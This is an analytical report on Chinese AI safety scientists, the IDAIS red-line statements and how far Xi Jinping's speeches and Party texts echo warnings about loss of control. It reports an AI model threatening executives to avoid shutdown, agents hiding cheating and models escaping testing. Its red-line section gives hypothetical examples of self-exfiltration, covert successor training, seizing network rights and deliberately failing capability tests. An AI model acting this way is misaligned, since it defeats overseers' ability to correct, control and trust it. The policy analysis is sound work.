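# Chinese AI safety scientists and their influence on Xi Jinping's leadership

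## The scientists, their warnings and their official positions

A small group of senior Chinese scientists and policy scholars publicly warns about the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. They worry most about loss of control (失控), where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down a system, and existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The best known members are the computer scientists Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin and Zeng Yi and the policy scholar Xue Lan. Fu Ying, a retired diplomat, argues much of their case abroad.

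Anyone trying to predict Chinese policy needs to know whether these warnings affect what Xi Jinping and the Communist Party's Politburo think and do. Nobody outside the leadership can observe that directly, and the public evidence is thin. It consists of the scientists' contact with Xi, the wording of Party texts, and the government's decisions.

### Who decides, and what they mean by anquan

Xi leads the Party as general secretary and the state as president. The Politburo, made up of some two dozen Party leaders, ranks below him, and its much smaller Standing Committee holds the most power. The State Council, the cabinet, runs the ministries. The Cyberspace Administration, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the industry ministry have together shaped the rules on AI, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a paper by Singer, Elmgren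 and Guest (2025) for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. Scholars enter lower down, through advisory committees, and can shape a ministry's document without any contact with Xi. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) argues that they still have a stronger voice than their American peers, because academics fill the government's advisory bodies while Chinese executives mostly keep out of public policy debates.

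The Chinese word anquan (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so a scientist who warns about anquan and an official who promises it may be talking about different things. An official call for AI anquan can refer to extreme risks from powerful systems, to the cybersecurity of a model, or to keeping politically sensitive content out of a chatbot's answers. For years Party leaders spoke of keeping AI anquan, reliable and controllable, and Sheehan concludes from the context that they mostly meant national security and sovereign control.

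Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in a newsletter on Chinese AI, concludes that the scientists can be taken at their word, with some reservations. Prominent people avoid contradicting the Party line and sometimes repeat a message on instruction, but they have considerable room to speak freely where the leadership has not yet settled its view. The essay also rejects the idea that the scientists are putting on a show for foreigners, since most of the remarks it covers come from Chinese speeches to Chinese audiences. That argument applies a little less well to Yao and Zeng, who made several of their starkest remarks at international meetings.

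### Five careers and what they have said

Andrew Yao (姚期智) has the most scientific prestige. A native of Shanghai, he moved to the United States in 1967, won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, in 2000, and returned to China in 2004 to join Tsinghua University in Beijing (Jin 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). There he created the Yao Class, a very selective programme whose graduates have founded leading AI start-ups, and he is now dean of Tsinghua's College of AI. Sheehan calls him perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China. Neither Sheehan nor Singer and colleagues mention him having a seat on a government committee. His influence comes from his reputation, his students and a public letter of praise that Xi sent him in 2024.

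Yao began mentioning AI safety in talks around 2020 and became more insistent in 2023. That October, he and Xue Lan co-wrote a paper with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calling on big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Singer and colleagues quote his remarks at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, where he said that people had found a way to create "a new species" many times more powerful than themselves. He added, "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

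In June 2025 Yao warned, "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." The quotation appears in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by a US institute that favours international limits on AI and chose its examples accordingly. Daniel Fu's *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (2025) reports that Yao's evidence was a model that had tried to avoid a shutdown by sending threatening emails to company executives. A month later Yao told Jin he was concerned because AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design, while artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at about the human level, is coming faster than people had anticipated.

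Yao's tone varies with the occasion. At the same conference in July 2026, he talked about AI as a teammate in research and urged universities to adapt quickly. *知名院士，发出警醒*, 王's (2026) account for the magazine China Newsweek, contains no warning about extinction. This is weak evidence that Yao changed his mind, because the session was about science and he had signed a joint statement on AI-enabled attacks in London three months earlier.

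Zhang Yaqin (张亚勤), a former president of the search and AI company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (清华大学智能产业研究院). The institute's notice on the London meeting, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), describes him as a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and lists no government advisory post. He has also been a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that Bengio leads. Zhang signed the 2023 statement on extinction and the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) records that he also signed the London text, whose signatories asked states to act together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. A signature is weaker evidence of someone's own reasoning than a speech, but three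 in three years suggest a settled position.

Xue Lan (薛澜) has the closest ties to government. He is dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua's international master's programme, and of the university's Institute for AI International Governance. Singer and colleagues describe him as an important external adviser to the State Council. He also chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, whose 2021 ethical norms call for AI to always remain under human control. Zeng Yi has worked with him on the committee.

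His own warnings are drier than Yao's. In March 2025, at the Boao Forum, a large annual conference in Hainan, he suggested clear red lines for AI applications, meaning things that AI systems must never do, or be built to do, whatever the benefit. Ji's *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government 'red lines' in AI applications* reported the proposal alongside other advisers' worries about jobs and data security. The proposal is hard to read as a warning about AI escaping human control.

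Xue came closer to that subject on 29 April 2026 (30 April in Beijing), at a panel on existential risk from AI held by US senator Bernie Sanders. He called international efforts "fragmented", according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, and blamed uncertainty about the risks, governance that moves more slowly than the technology, and geopolitics. Asked about China, he described "agile" regulation, in which officials write rules quickly, accept that they will have gaps, fix them later, and avoid heavy punishment unless the public interest is in clear danger. He also proposed "safe zones" for joint work between the US and China. According to Tsinghua's I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), these would cover safety technology, mutual recognition of standards and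 shared monitoring of risks.

Of these scientists, Zeng Yi (曾毅) speaks most often about extinction. He made his career at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he worked on brain-inspired AI and ethics. He directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to run safety tests on Chinese models. He sits on the national AI governance committee, served on a UN advisory body on AI, and held China's seat on the expert panel of the International AI Safety Report. The report's Chinese summary, *国际人工智能安全报告* (2025), states that governments nominated the panel's national members, so someone in the Chinese government was willing to have a man with his views represent the country.

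In July 2023 Zeng told the UN Security Council that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction exists in both the short and the long term. He said nobody has given superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people, any practical reason to protect humankind. He repeated the warning almost word for word at the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2026, where he explained that the short-term risk exists because people have not yet found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses. The report, 观察者网's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), lists his post as a chair at Renmin University.

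In February 2026 he told a commentator from People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, that "it is better to slow down a bit." China Daily published excerpts as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with the usual disclaimer that the opinions were not necessarily its own. The official press can therefore print the warning, but that does not amount to endorsing it.

Fu Ying (傅莹) is the group's diplomatic ally. A former vice minister of foreign affairs, she leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held talks on AI and national security with American think tanks. In 2019 she led the drafting of AI principles, one of which was that AI should be safe (or secure) and controllable. In February 2025 she presented CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, in Paris and called on the major AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks despite their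 rivalry.

### Where they part ways

Two short public statements show roughly how far each person will go in warning publicly about AI. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) named its three Chinese backers as Zhang, Zeng and Zhan Xianyuan, a younger Tsinghua scientist. Yao, Xue and Fu Ying are not among those three, or among the names displayed with the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*.

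The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* goes much further. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Yao and Zhang both signed, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. Zeng said on the Sanders panel that he and Xue had also raised the statement. The institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, also names Zhang Peng, who heads the Chinese model developer Zhipu, as a signatory.

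Xue's position is the least clear. If Zeng is right, Xue wants a ban on the most powerful systems, yet he also describes with approval a domestic regime that is lenient with companies. These views are compatible if superintelligence is still some way off and everyday regulation deals with chatbots and fraud. In these remarks, he has not said how a government would move from lenient regulation to a ban.

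Their proposed remedies reflect their professions. Xue wants institutional measures such as standards, monitoring and channels between rival states. Yao wants far more funding for research. Zeng agrees that safety work must come first but doubts that it can ever be complete. On the Sanders panel he cited Gödel and Turing, who showed that mathematics contains questions no procedure can settle, and inferred that provably safe AI may be impossible. That inference is hasty, because those results rule out one method that could check every possible program, and engineers can still prove things about a particular one. Zeng also hopes for a superintelligence with its own moral intuition and altruism, because he expects current training with human feedback to fail on a system smarter than the people training it.

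Fu Ying, an ally of the Chinese group, and Bengio, its most famous foreign partner, disagree about open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Bengio has warned that releasing ever more powerful models this way could have catastrophic results. Fu answered him directly in a newspaper article in February 2025. She granted that open models may be easier to misuse, as Singer and colleagues report, but argued that their transparency helps people find problems, and that on balance they are safer than the closed systems of leading Western companies. Her argument also supports her country's commercial interest, since many of the world's leading open-source developers are Chinese, though this does not make her wrong.

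The vocabulary of AI risk is also disputed. An article on the website of Tsinghua's CISS, the centre Fu Ying leads, treats the definition of AI risk as a new field of international competition and "existential risks" as an American emphasis. But Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, used the phrase in April 2025 when she urged Washington and Beijing to tackle such risks together.

### The other advisers

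Xi's government also hears plenty of other advice. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and a state-backed programme to build AGI, compares AI development to the Mao-era nuclear-weapon and satellite programme. He wants the state to push ahead, but by a different route from today's large models. In April 2025 he described the field as "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance". Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, complains that enthusiasts make general promises based on isolated successes. Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration, sees a wide gap between large models and useful production tools.

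Daniel Fu, who collected these remarks, treats doubt about large models as the prevailing view among Chinese experts. His survey evidence is weak because the data came out in March 2023, before China had a chatbot of its own. The doubts still matter for the safety group, because an official who thinks the technology is oversold has little reason to fear losing control of it.

Gao Wen has expressed both attitudes. In 2021 he and his co-authors wrote that if an AGI began to improve itself, the outcome would "inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures. By July 2024 he was describing AGI as a distant possibility. When Sheehan wrote that August, Gao was the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI, a meeting at which an expert lectures the top leaders. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause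 in training the largest models. He later told an interviewer that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield.

Singer and colleagues call the safety group's view a minority position in a policy landscape still heavily focused on development and competitiveness. They drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents, but they give no count of advisers on either side, so "minority" is an informed impression from June 2025. Whether the critics are a minority also depends on who counts as one. Daniel Fu places Yao and Zeng in a growing body of AI sceptics, alongside economists who fear lost jobs and wasted provincial investment. This grouping makes the critics look numerous, but most of the ones he quotes are not worried about losing control of AI.

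## The International Dialogues on AI Safety and the Beijing red lines

The group's most detailed joint proposals come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of closed meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, convened the first in October 2023. They met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Four later meetings, in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, each produced a signed statement.

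### How the meetings work

The Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded, organises the series. The forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories and began as a project of FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety. Local partners share the hosting. These were the Beijing Academy of AI in Beijing, and Yao's Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory in Shanghai.

In Venice, the scientists spent the first half of the meeting on their statement and then presented it to policy experts and former heads of state, according to the organisers' report, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Outsiders see the final text and its signatories, but not the arguments that led to it. Two versions of the Venice text give a rare hint of the bargaining. The version Gardels printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* recommends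 research funds that would eventually equal a third of AI research and development, while IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) has only "a significant fraction". Gardels, who co-founded the institute that hosted the meeting, probably worked from a draft that was later softened, though his version could be the later one.

The Oxford statement already contained much of the later programme. Its 19 signatories, listed in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), wrote that AI may pose an existential risk in the coming decades. They wanted governments to register powerful models, monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. They also wanted red lines that, if crossed, would require the immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies, but they did not define those lines.

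### Beijing, March 2024

The definitions came from the second meeting, held on 10 and 11 March 2024 at the Aman Summer Palace, a Beijing hotel. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists thirteen Chinese signatories. Yao, Zhang, Xue, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi signed, as did Yang Yaodong of Peking University and three present or former heads of the Beijing Academy of AI, including Huang Tiejun. The other four came from business: Zhang Peng of Zhipu, ByteDance's head of research Li Hang, Tian Tian of RealAI and the investor Tian Suning.

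Chinese officials joined on the second day, along with company executives. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' own account, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks* described their presence as a sign of tacit official endorsement. The scientists had largely settled the text before the officials arrived, so the officials probably did not help write it. Their attendance shows that someone in government was willing to listen, but neither account gives an official's name, rank or ministry, so it is unclear how senior that person was.

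### The five lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five lines and leaves room for more.

The first red line forbids any AI system that could copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. A model would cross the line if it moved its own weights, the numbers that make it up, onto a rented server without approval, or if it trained a stronger successor while its operators thought it was doing something else.

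The red line on power seeking is that no AI system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to fix a billing error. If the agent gives itself administrator rights over the whole network and keeps them, it has probably crossed this line.

The red line on weapons forbids systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or that violate the Biological or Chemical Weapons Convention. A model would cross it by guiding a chemistry student through making a nerve agent, but not by repeating a paragraph from a school textbook.

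No AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. An agent that broke into a hospital's network and locked its records would clearly violate this rule.

The red line on deception covers only an AI system's ability to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines. It does not cover lies about unrelated subjects, such as the weather. A model would cross it if it could reliably convince testers that it was harmless by deliberately failing tests of its knowledge of pathogens.

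The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid AI systems from even being able to do these things, so a laboratory could cross them with a model that had never misbehaved. The line on power seeking forbids only actions.

To keep systems from crossing the red lines, the signatories wanted each state to register models and training runs above a threshold of computing power or capability. Governments would then know what existed on their territory and could stop its distribution. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross a line, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. An international audit would compare each country's rules with a global standard, and its access to world markets would depend on the result. The text does not name an auditor. The signatories also asked developers and government funders to put at least a third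 of their AI research and development budgets into safety, the same share that Yao and Xue had demanded of big companies in 2023.

### What Venice, Shanghai and London added

In Venice in September 2024, the scientists turned to enforcement. They called AI safety a "global public good", a benefit that no country can secure alone. The phrase was already in the English text from Oxford, but the Chinese version has 共同利益, "common interest". Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) gives the Venice wording as 全球公共产品, the standard Chinese term for a global public good. This wording is relevant to whether Xi borrowed the term.

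The Venice signatories proposed an international body through which national safety authorities would agree on registration, incident reporting, tripwires and contingency plans. They also called for early-warning thresholds, capability levels at which a model may be approaching a red line. Limited testing would be enough for models below a threshold, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States would also fund ways to check one another's claims, including mechanisms built into AI chips. Futurism found the statement relatively vague about what the risks are and how they would arise.

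In the Shanghai statement of July 2025, the signatories wrote that some AI systems already show the capability and propensity to "undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and warned that future systems may deceive people and escape control. They asked for safety assurance from developers, verifiable global red lines and research into systems that are safe by design. Brian Tse, chief executive of the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, was among the signatories. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that much of the statement repeated earlier ones but describes it as more urgent.

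Two of the Shanghai signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank that advises on policy and helps set technical standards. Their signatures link the dialogues more closely to the Chinese state than any professor's does, but they do not amount to government endorsement.

The London statement of April 2026 was mainly about misuse. The signatories predicted that people or groups with minimal capacity would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. In the full text, which 清华大学智能产业研究院 reprinted, they stress that nobody can recall an open model after its release and that the US and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. They mention loss of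 control over autonomous systems only near the end, as one of the future risks for which the cyber threat should serve as a warning.

Yao is the only one of the three best-placed Chinese signatories with an unbroken record:

| Statement | Yao | Zhang | Xue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | signed | signed | not listed |
| Beijing, March 2024 | signed | signed | signed |
| Venice, September 2024 | signed | lists conflict | signed |
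| Shanghai, July 2025 | signed | signed | signed |
| London, April 2026 | signed | signed | not named |

Zhang helped convene the Venice meeting, so his absence from one of the organisers' lists may be a clerical error. For London, Tsinghua University names Yao and Zhang as signatories but does not mention Xue, so it is unclear whether he signed.

Taken together, the five statements ask governments to:

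- register the most capable models and large training runs;
- make developers show that a system is safe before they release it, and have outsiders check the evidence;
- agree on international red lines and on ways to verify that others respect them;
- report AI incidents to one another and plan for emergencies, including rapid shutdown;
- fund far more safety research, with at least a third of public AI research spending as the target in the Oxford and Beijing texts;
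- protect critical infrastructure, build their own capacity to test models, and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

### Can anyone test for power seeking or deception?

The weakest word in the Beijing text is "unduly", which qualifies its red line on power seeking. An agent may acquire money, access or computing power just to do its job, and the signatories did not say how much is too much. Later attempts to make red lines testable have mostly focused on other risks. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework, and an accompanying technical report assessed 18 leading models against it. The report covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, scheming, self-replication and collusion, but has no separate category for power seeking. A World Economic Forum (2025) article that cites the Beijing statement also uses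 concrete acts as examples, such as unauthorised self-replication and breaking into computer systems.

Deception is easier to define but harder to detect. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* described AI agents that had launched coordinated cyberattacks in 2026 and altered their answers to hide their cheating. Their behavior became known because the concealment failed. The Beijing red line covers systems that deceive consistently, and no test can count the deceptions that go undetected. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still treats measuring AI risk, models' propensities and loss of control as research problems.

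The signatories conceded part of this in Venice, where they wrote that testing gives only a coarse picture of a model and cannot guarantee safety. They proposed safety cases, which require the developer to show that a model is safe, so a regulator would not have to prove that it deceives. That is a good answer in principle, but somebody still has to decide what evidence is convincing. Yao complains that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of older algorithms, and Zeng doubts that provably safe AI is possible. The Beijing text can still be applied if they are right, because it accepts rigorous tests as an alternative to proof, but those tests have the limits that the signatories described in Venice.

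Tse defended drawing lines early in remarks from the Seoul AI summit that Concordia AI published. He argued that high uncertainty and high stakes call for precaution, and therefore for an urgent effort to agree on which risks are intolerable. Broad agreement seems possible. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who signed the Beijing statement, reported "remarkable agreement" in Beijing on safety and the red lines, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024).

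Specific red lines are harder to agree on. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on an expert meeting in Athens, lists seven areas for red lines, including loss of control, but warns that the specific lines did not have the participants' full consensus. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, Dong writes that deciding where to draw the lines will remain political even with good verification. Words like "unduly" and "substantially" in the Beijing red lines leave plenty of room for political disagreement.

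### Self-improvement when AI already does the research

The Beijing red line on self-improvement allows AI systems to improve themselves with human approval and assistance. A researcher who signs off on a training run that AI agents designed has given that approval, so on this reading most current practice still complies. A flat ban on AI improving AI would have failed by now, because AI systems already do much of the research at leading laboratories.

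But the approval may mean little, because the text sets no minimum for what the person giving it must know or do. One person can authorise a thousand experiments without understanding any of them. The red line can also be read more strictly, since it forbids systems that are *able* to improve themselves without people, and an AI that does most of the work under supervision may be close to doing it alone.

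*Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), from CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement itself, in which AI builds better AI that then builds even better AI. The London text, from five months earlier, does not mention it. The Beijing line therefore still applies to a model that acts without its operators' knowledge, but it does little to restrain a laboratory that is in a hurry and willing to approve whatever its agents propose.

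### Whom the signatures bind

The statements are not legally binding. They have no procedure for joining, reporting or punishing violations, and the executives' signatures did not commit Zhipu or ByteDance to spend a third of their research budgets on safety. Bengio told the Financial Times that governments should impose the red lines, and the London text calls for "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

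Gardels defends the professors by citing the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War starting in 1957 and, in his account, helped bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He argues that only disinterested scientists who know the technology from the inside have the moral weight to correct the course of AI. Pugwash does show that unofficial talks can help lead to treaties, but states still had to sign them, and the first took six years. "Disinterested" also overstates the scientists' independence, since the Venice signatories included Zhipu's chief scientist and a researcher at Anthropic.

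*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* quotes Zhang making a bolder claim, that the statements are a credible reference for many governments' policies and regulations, "including China". He helped found the series and gave no example, so only the Chinese government's own decisions could confirm this.

Dong (2025) is more sceptical, writing in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that conference after conference has identified shared risks, but the apparent consensus masks a paradox. Events since then offer some support for both views. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, signed by more than 70 organisations according to The Verge Today, set a deadline of the end of 2026 for an international political agreement.

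In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a UN Security Council meeting that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). This standard is close to the burden of proof in the Beijing statement. OpenAI's models had by then escaped internal testing and hacked another firm, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports. In 2023 the Oxford signatories had asked governments to track AI incidents, and at the 2026 meeting Bengio was still asking for a common definition of an AI incident.

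## Contact with Xi and the wording of Party texts

The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?*, published in August 2024, makes the best-known claim that the leadership listens to the scientists. It describes Yao, Zhang, Xue and Zeng as members of "a clique of elite scientists with the Communist Party's ear". Its evidence is a letter from Xi to Yao, study sessions for Party leaders and the wording of Party documents. The article does not mention any of the four speaking to Xi about AI.

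### A letter, a visit and the reports nobody sees

The Chinese text of Xi's letter to Yao, dated 11 June 2024, has only two sentences of substance. In one, Xi praises Yao's twenty years of teaching and research at Tsinghua. In the other, he asks Yao to keep finding ways to train talented people in China, to bring disciplines together and to help the country achieve self-reliance in science and technology. The letter does not mention AI or its risks, so The Economist is wrong to describe it as praise for Yao's work on AI.

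Xi was also replying to a letter from Yao, not seeking his advice. Yao had written about his teaching and research and his determination to contribute to China's "great rejuvenation", according to Xinhua's *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024). Xinhua did not report any mention of the dangers of AI in Yao's letter.

The letter still has some significance. Xi publicly honoured Yao in June 2024 even though Yao had already signed the Beijing red lines. Officials notice such signals, and a ministry probably finds it easier to invite a professor whom the general secretary has just praised. But Xi could admire Yao's students without knowing that Yao worries about AI risks.

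The Economist reports only one warning given to Xi in person. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, spoke to him about the catastrophic risks of AI in July 2023, on his last visit to Beijing. The Economist does not report how Xi responded. The visit was three months before the first IDAIS meeting, so any concern Xi later had about catastrophe could have started with Kissinger. American technology executives and former officials have since held informal talks with Chinese counterparts, known as the Kissinger Dialogues.

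Chinese scholars and official institutions also write the leadership internal reports (内参) that outsiders cannot see. If Xue or Yao has sent Xi a memorandum on loss of control, it would be better evidence than anything public, but hardly anyone would know about it. The lack of recorded conversations is therefore only weak evidence that none took place.

### Who lectures the Politburo

The Economist also writes that AI risk became a subject of study sessions for Party leaders shortly after the Beijing meeting of March 2024. It does not name the sessions. They cannot have been Politburo sessions devoted to AI, because the Politburo held its first in 2018 and its second in April 2025, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford project's collection of specialists' comments on the 2025 session. The Economist may have meant lower-level Party meetings, or sessions on another subject in which AI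 came up.

An expert is unlikely to change Xi's mind at a Politburo session. An anonymous article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes how the Party prepares one. Xi sets the topic, and Party staff choose an expert and shape the lecture to fit his priorities. One professor who lectured in 2013 needed more than three months to prepare, and a lecture can go through up to three dress rehearsals. Xi closes the session by telling the bureaucracy what he thinks, and ministries may quote his remarks for years. In 2021, for example, the industry ministry cited a 2019 session in its guidance on blockchain.

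The choice of lecturer shows what kind of expert the leadership is comfortable with. Gao Wen of Peking University gave the 2018 lecture, and Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the one in April 2025. Zheng works on computer vision, pattern recognition and robotics. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls him an "old-school machine learning researcher" from outside the areas now booming.

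ChinaTalk sees both men as closer to Bengio and Hinton than to Yann LeCun, the best-known AI pioneer to dismiss fears of extinction, but the evidence for this is thin. Gao's paper on the risks of AGI came out in 2021, three years after the Party chose him, so it cannot explain that choice. Zheng has called AI a double-edged sword and noted that people have used technology to cause disasters, which is much weaker than predicting that machines will escape control. He has also named giving machines "self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect" as one of the field's three big challenges, and few people worried about loss of control would list that as a goal.

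Neither lecturer signed the Beijing red lines. Of the signatories, Xue has the best record of access, having lectured at three study sessions, most recently on emergency management in 2019. None of these sessions was devoted to AI, but they show that the Party trusts him to lecture at them. Another session, in January 2026, covered future technologies in general. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, mentions it in DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's 2026 conference speech but does not name the lecturer.

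### What the leaders have said since 2018

At the 2018 session Xi called for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). At the time DigiChina translated anquan as "secure".

In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee, went a little further and called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. The Economist reads this as a reference to AI's potential to endanger people and calls it Xi's clearest signal yet that he takes the doomers seriously. The wording alone does not support that reading, but the decision lists AI alongside biological hazards and natural disasters, which suggests that anquan, the word translated here as "safety", means more than censorship.

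The study guide for Party officials is blunter, telling them to "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety" and to regulate before harm occurs. It also says that AI will determine the fate of all mankind and must always be controllable. The Economist repeats a claim that Xi edited the guide himself, but gives no source. If he did, the guide would be strong evidence of his views. Sheehan, writing in the same month, agreed that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but found it still tied to technological advancement and competition with other countries.

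In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges". He asked for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, and for faster work on laws and ethical guidelines. DigiChina's *Forum* published three interpretations of the official summary that differ on how much had changed.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called it Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date". He took it as a sign that China's AI safety movement was gaining influence, partly because he thought Xi had borrowed a phrase from the Venice statement. Toner was struck by how little had changed since earlier Party messages. She found no mention of large language models, agents, AGI or superintelligence, though she cautioned that one summary gives only a glimpse of the Party's thinking.

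Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI took a middle position. They pointed out that Chinese leaders had never before described AI risks as "unprecedented", and that safety got a whole paragraph where such documents usually give it a sentence or two. But Xi named no technology or scenario, and they concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" the existing position. They thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the session had dealt with frontier risks. Their caution deserves some weight because Concordia AI works on AI safety in China and would benefit from being able to report a breakthrough.

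The timing also suggests a trigger other than the scientists' warnings. In January 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model that drew the attention of the whole leadership. ChinaTalk notes that a few months of preparation from then would lead to April. Much of the summary is about chips, software and using AI in the economy.

Xi was more explicit in 2026. Arcesati reports that he warned about loss of control at the January session, during the discussion of future technologies as a whole. *Technological trade-offs* describes a speech from early that year, possibly the one he gave at that session, in which he mentioned "security problems" such as data theft.

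On 17 July Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). The government published the full text, whereas outsiders had seen only summaries of his most detailed earlier remarks on AI. Xi asked how people can "get along with thinking machines" and called for governments to take the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI seriously. He wanted laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". Near the end he asked for constant improvement of "measures to forestall loss of control".

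Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says in DigiChina's *Forum* that leaders used to put safety at the bottom of such speeches or mention it in passing. Xi had also given safety more attention at a national science conference a few days earlier, and she sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". That seems right, but Toner's observation from 2025 still holds for the words Xi himself uses. The Shanghai speech does not mention AGI, superintelligence or extinction, and most of it is about open source, growth and help for developing countries.

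Other leaders have different fears. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI on 13 September 2026. Thorbecke (2026) points out in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that the essay does not mention human extinction. Chen's first concern was that deepfakes and influence operations could destabilise society, and his second was cyberattacks.

### The Qiushi essay of November 2026

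Two months later, Qiushi, the Party's main theory journal, printed the strongest sentence so far in an essay on the global governance of AI, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), in its 16 November issue. The essay said that frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints. It added that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and that risks threatening human survival might even appear.

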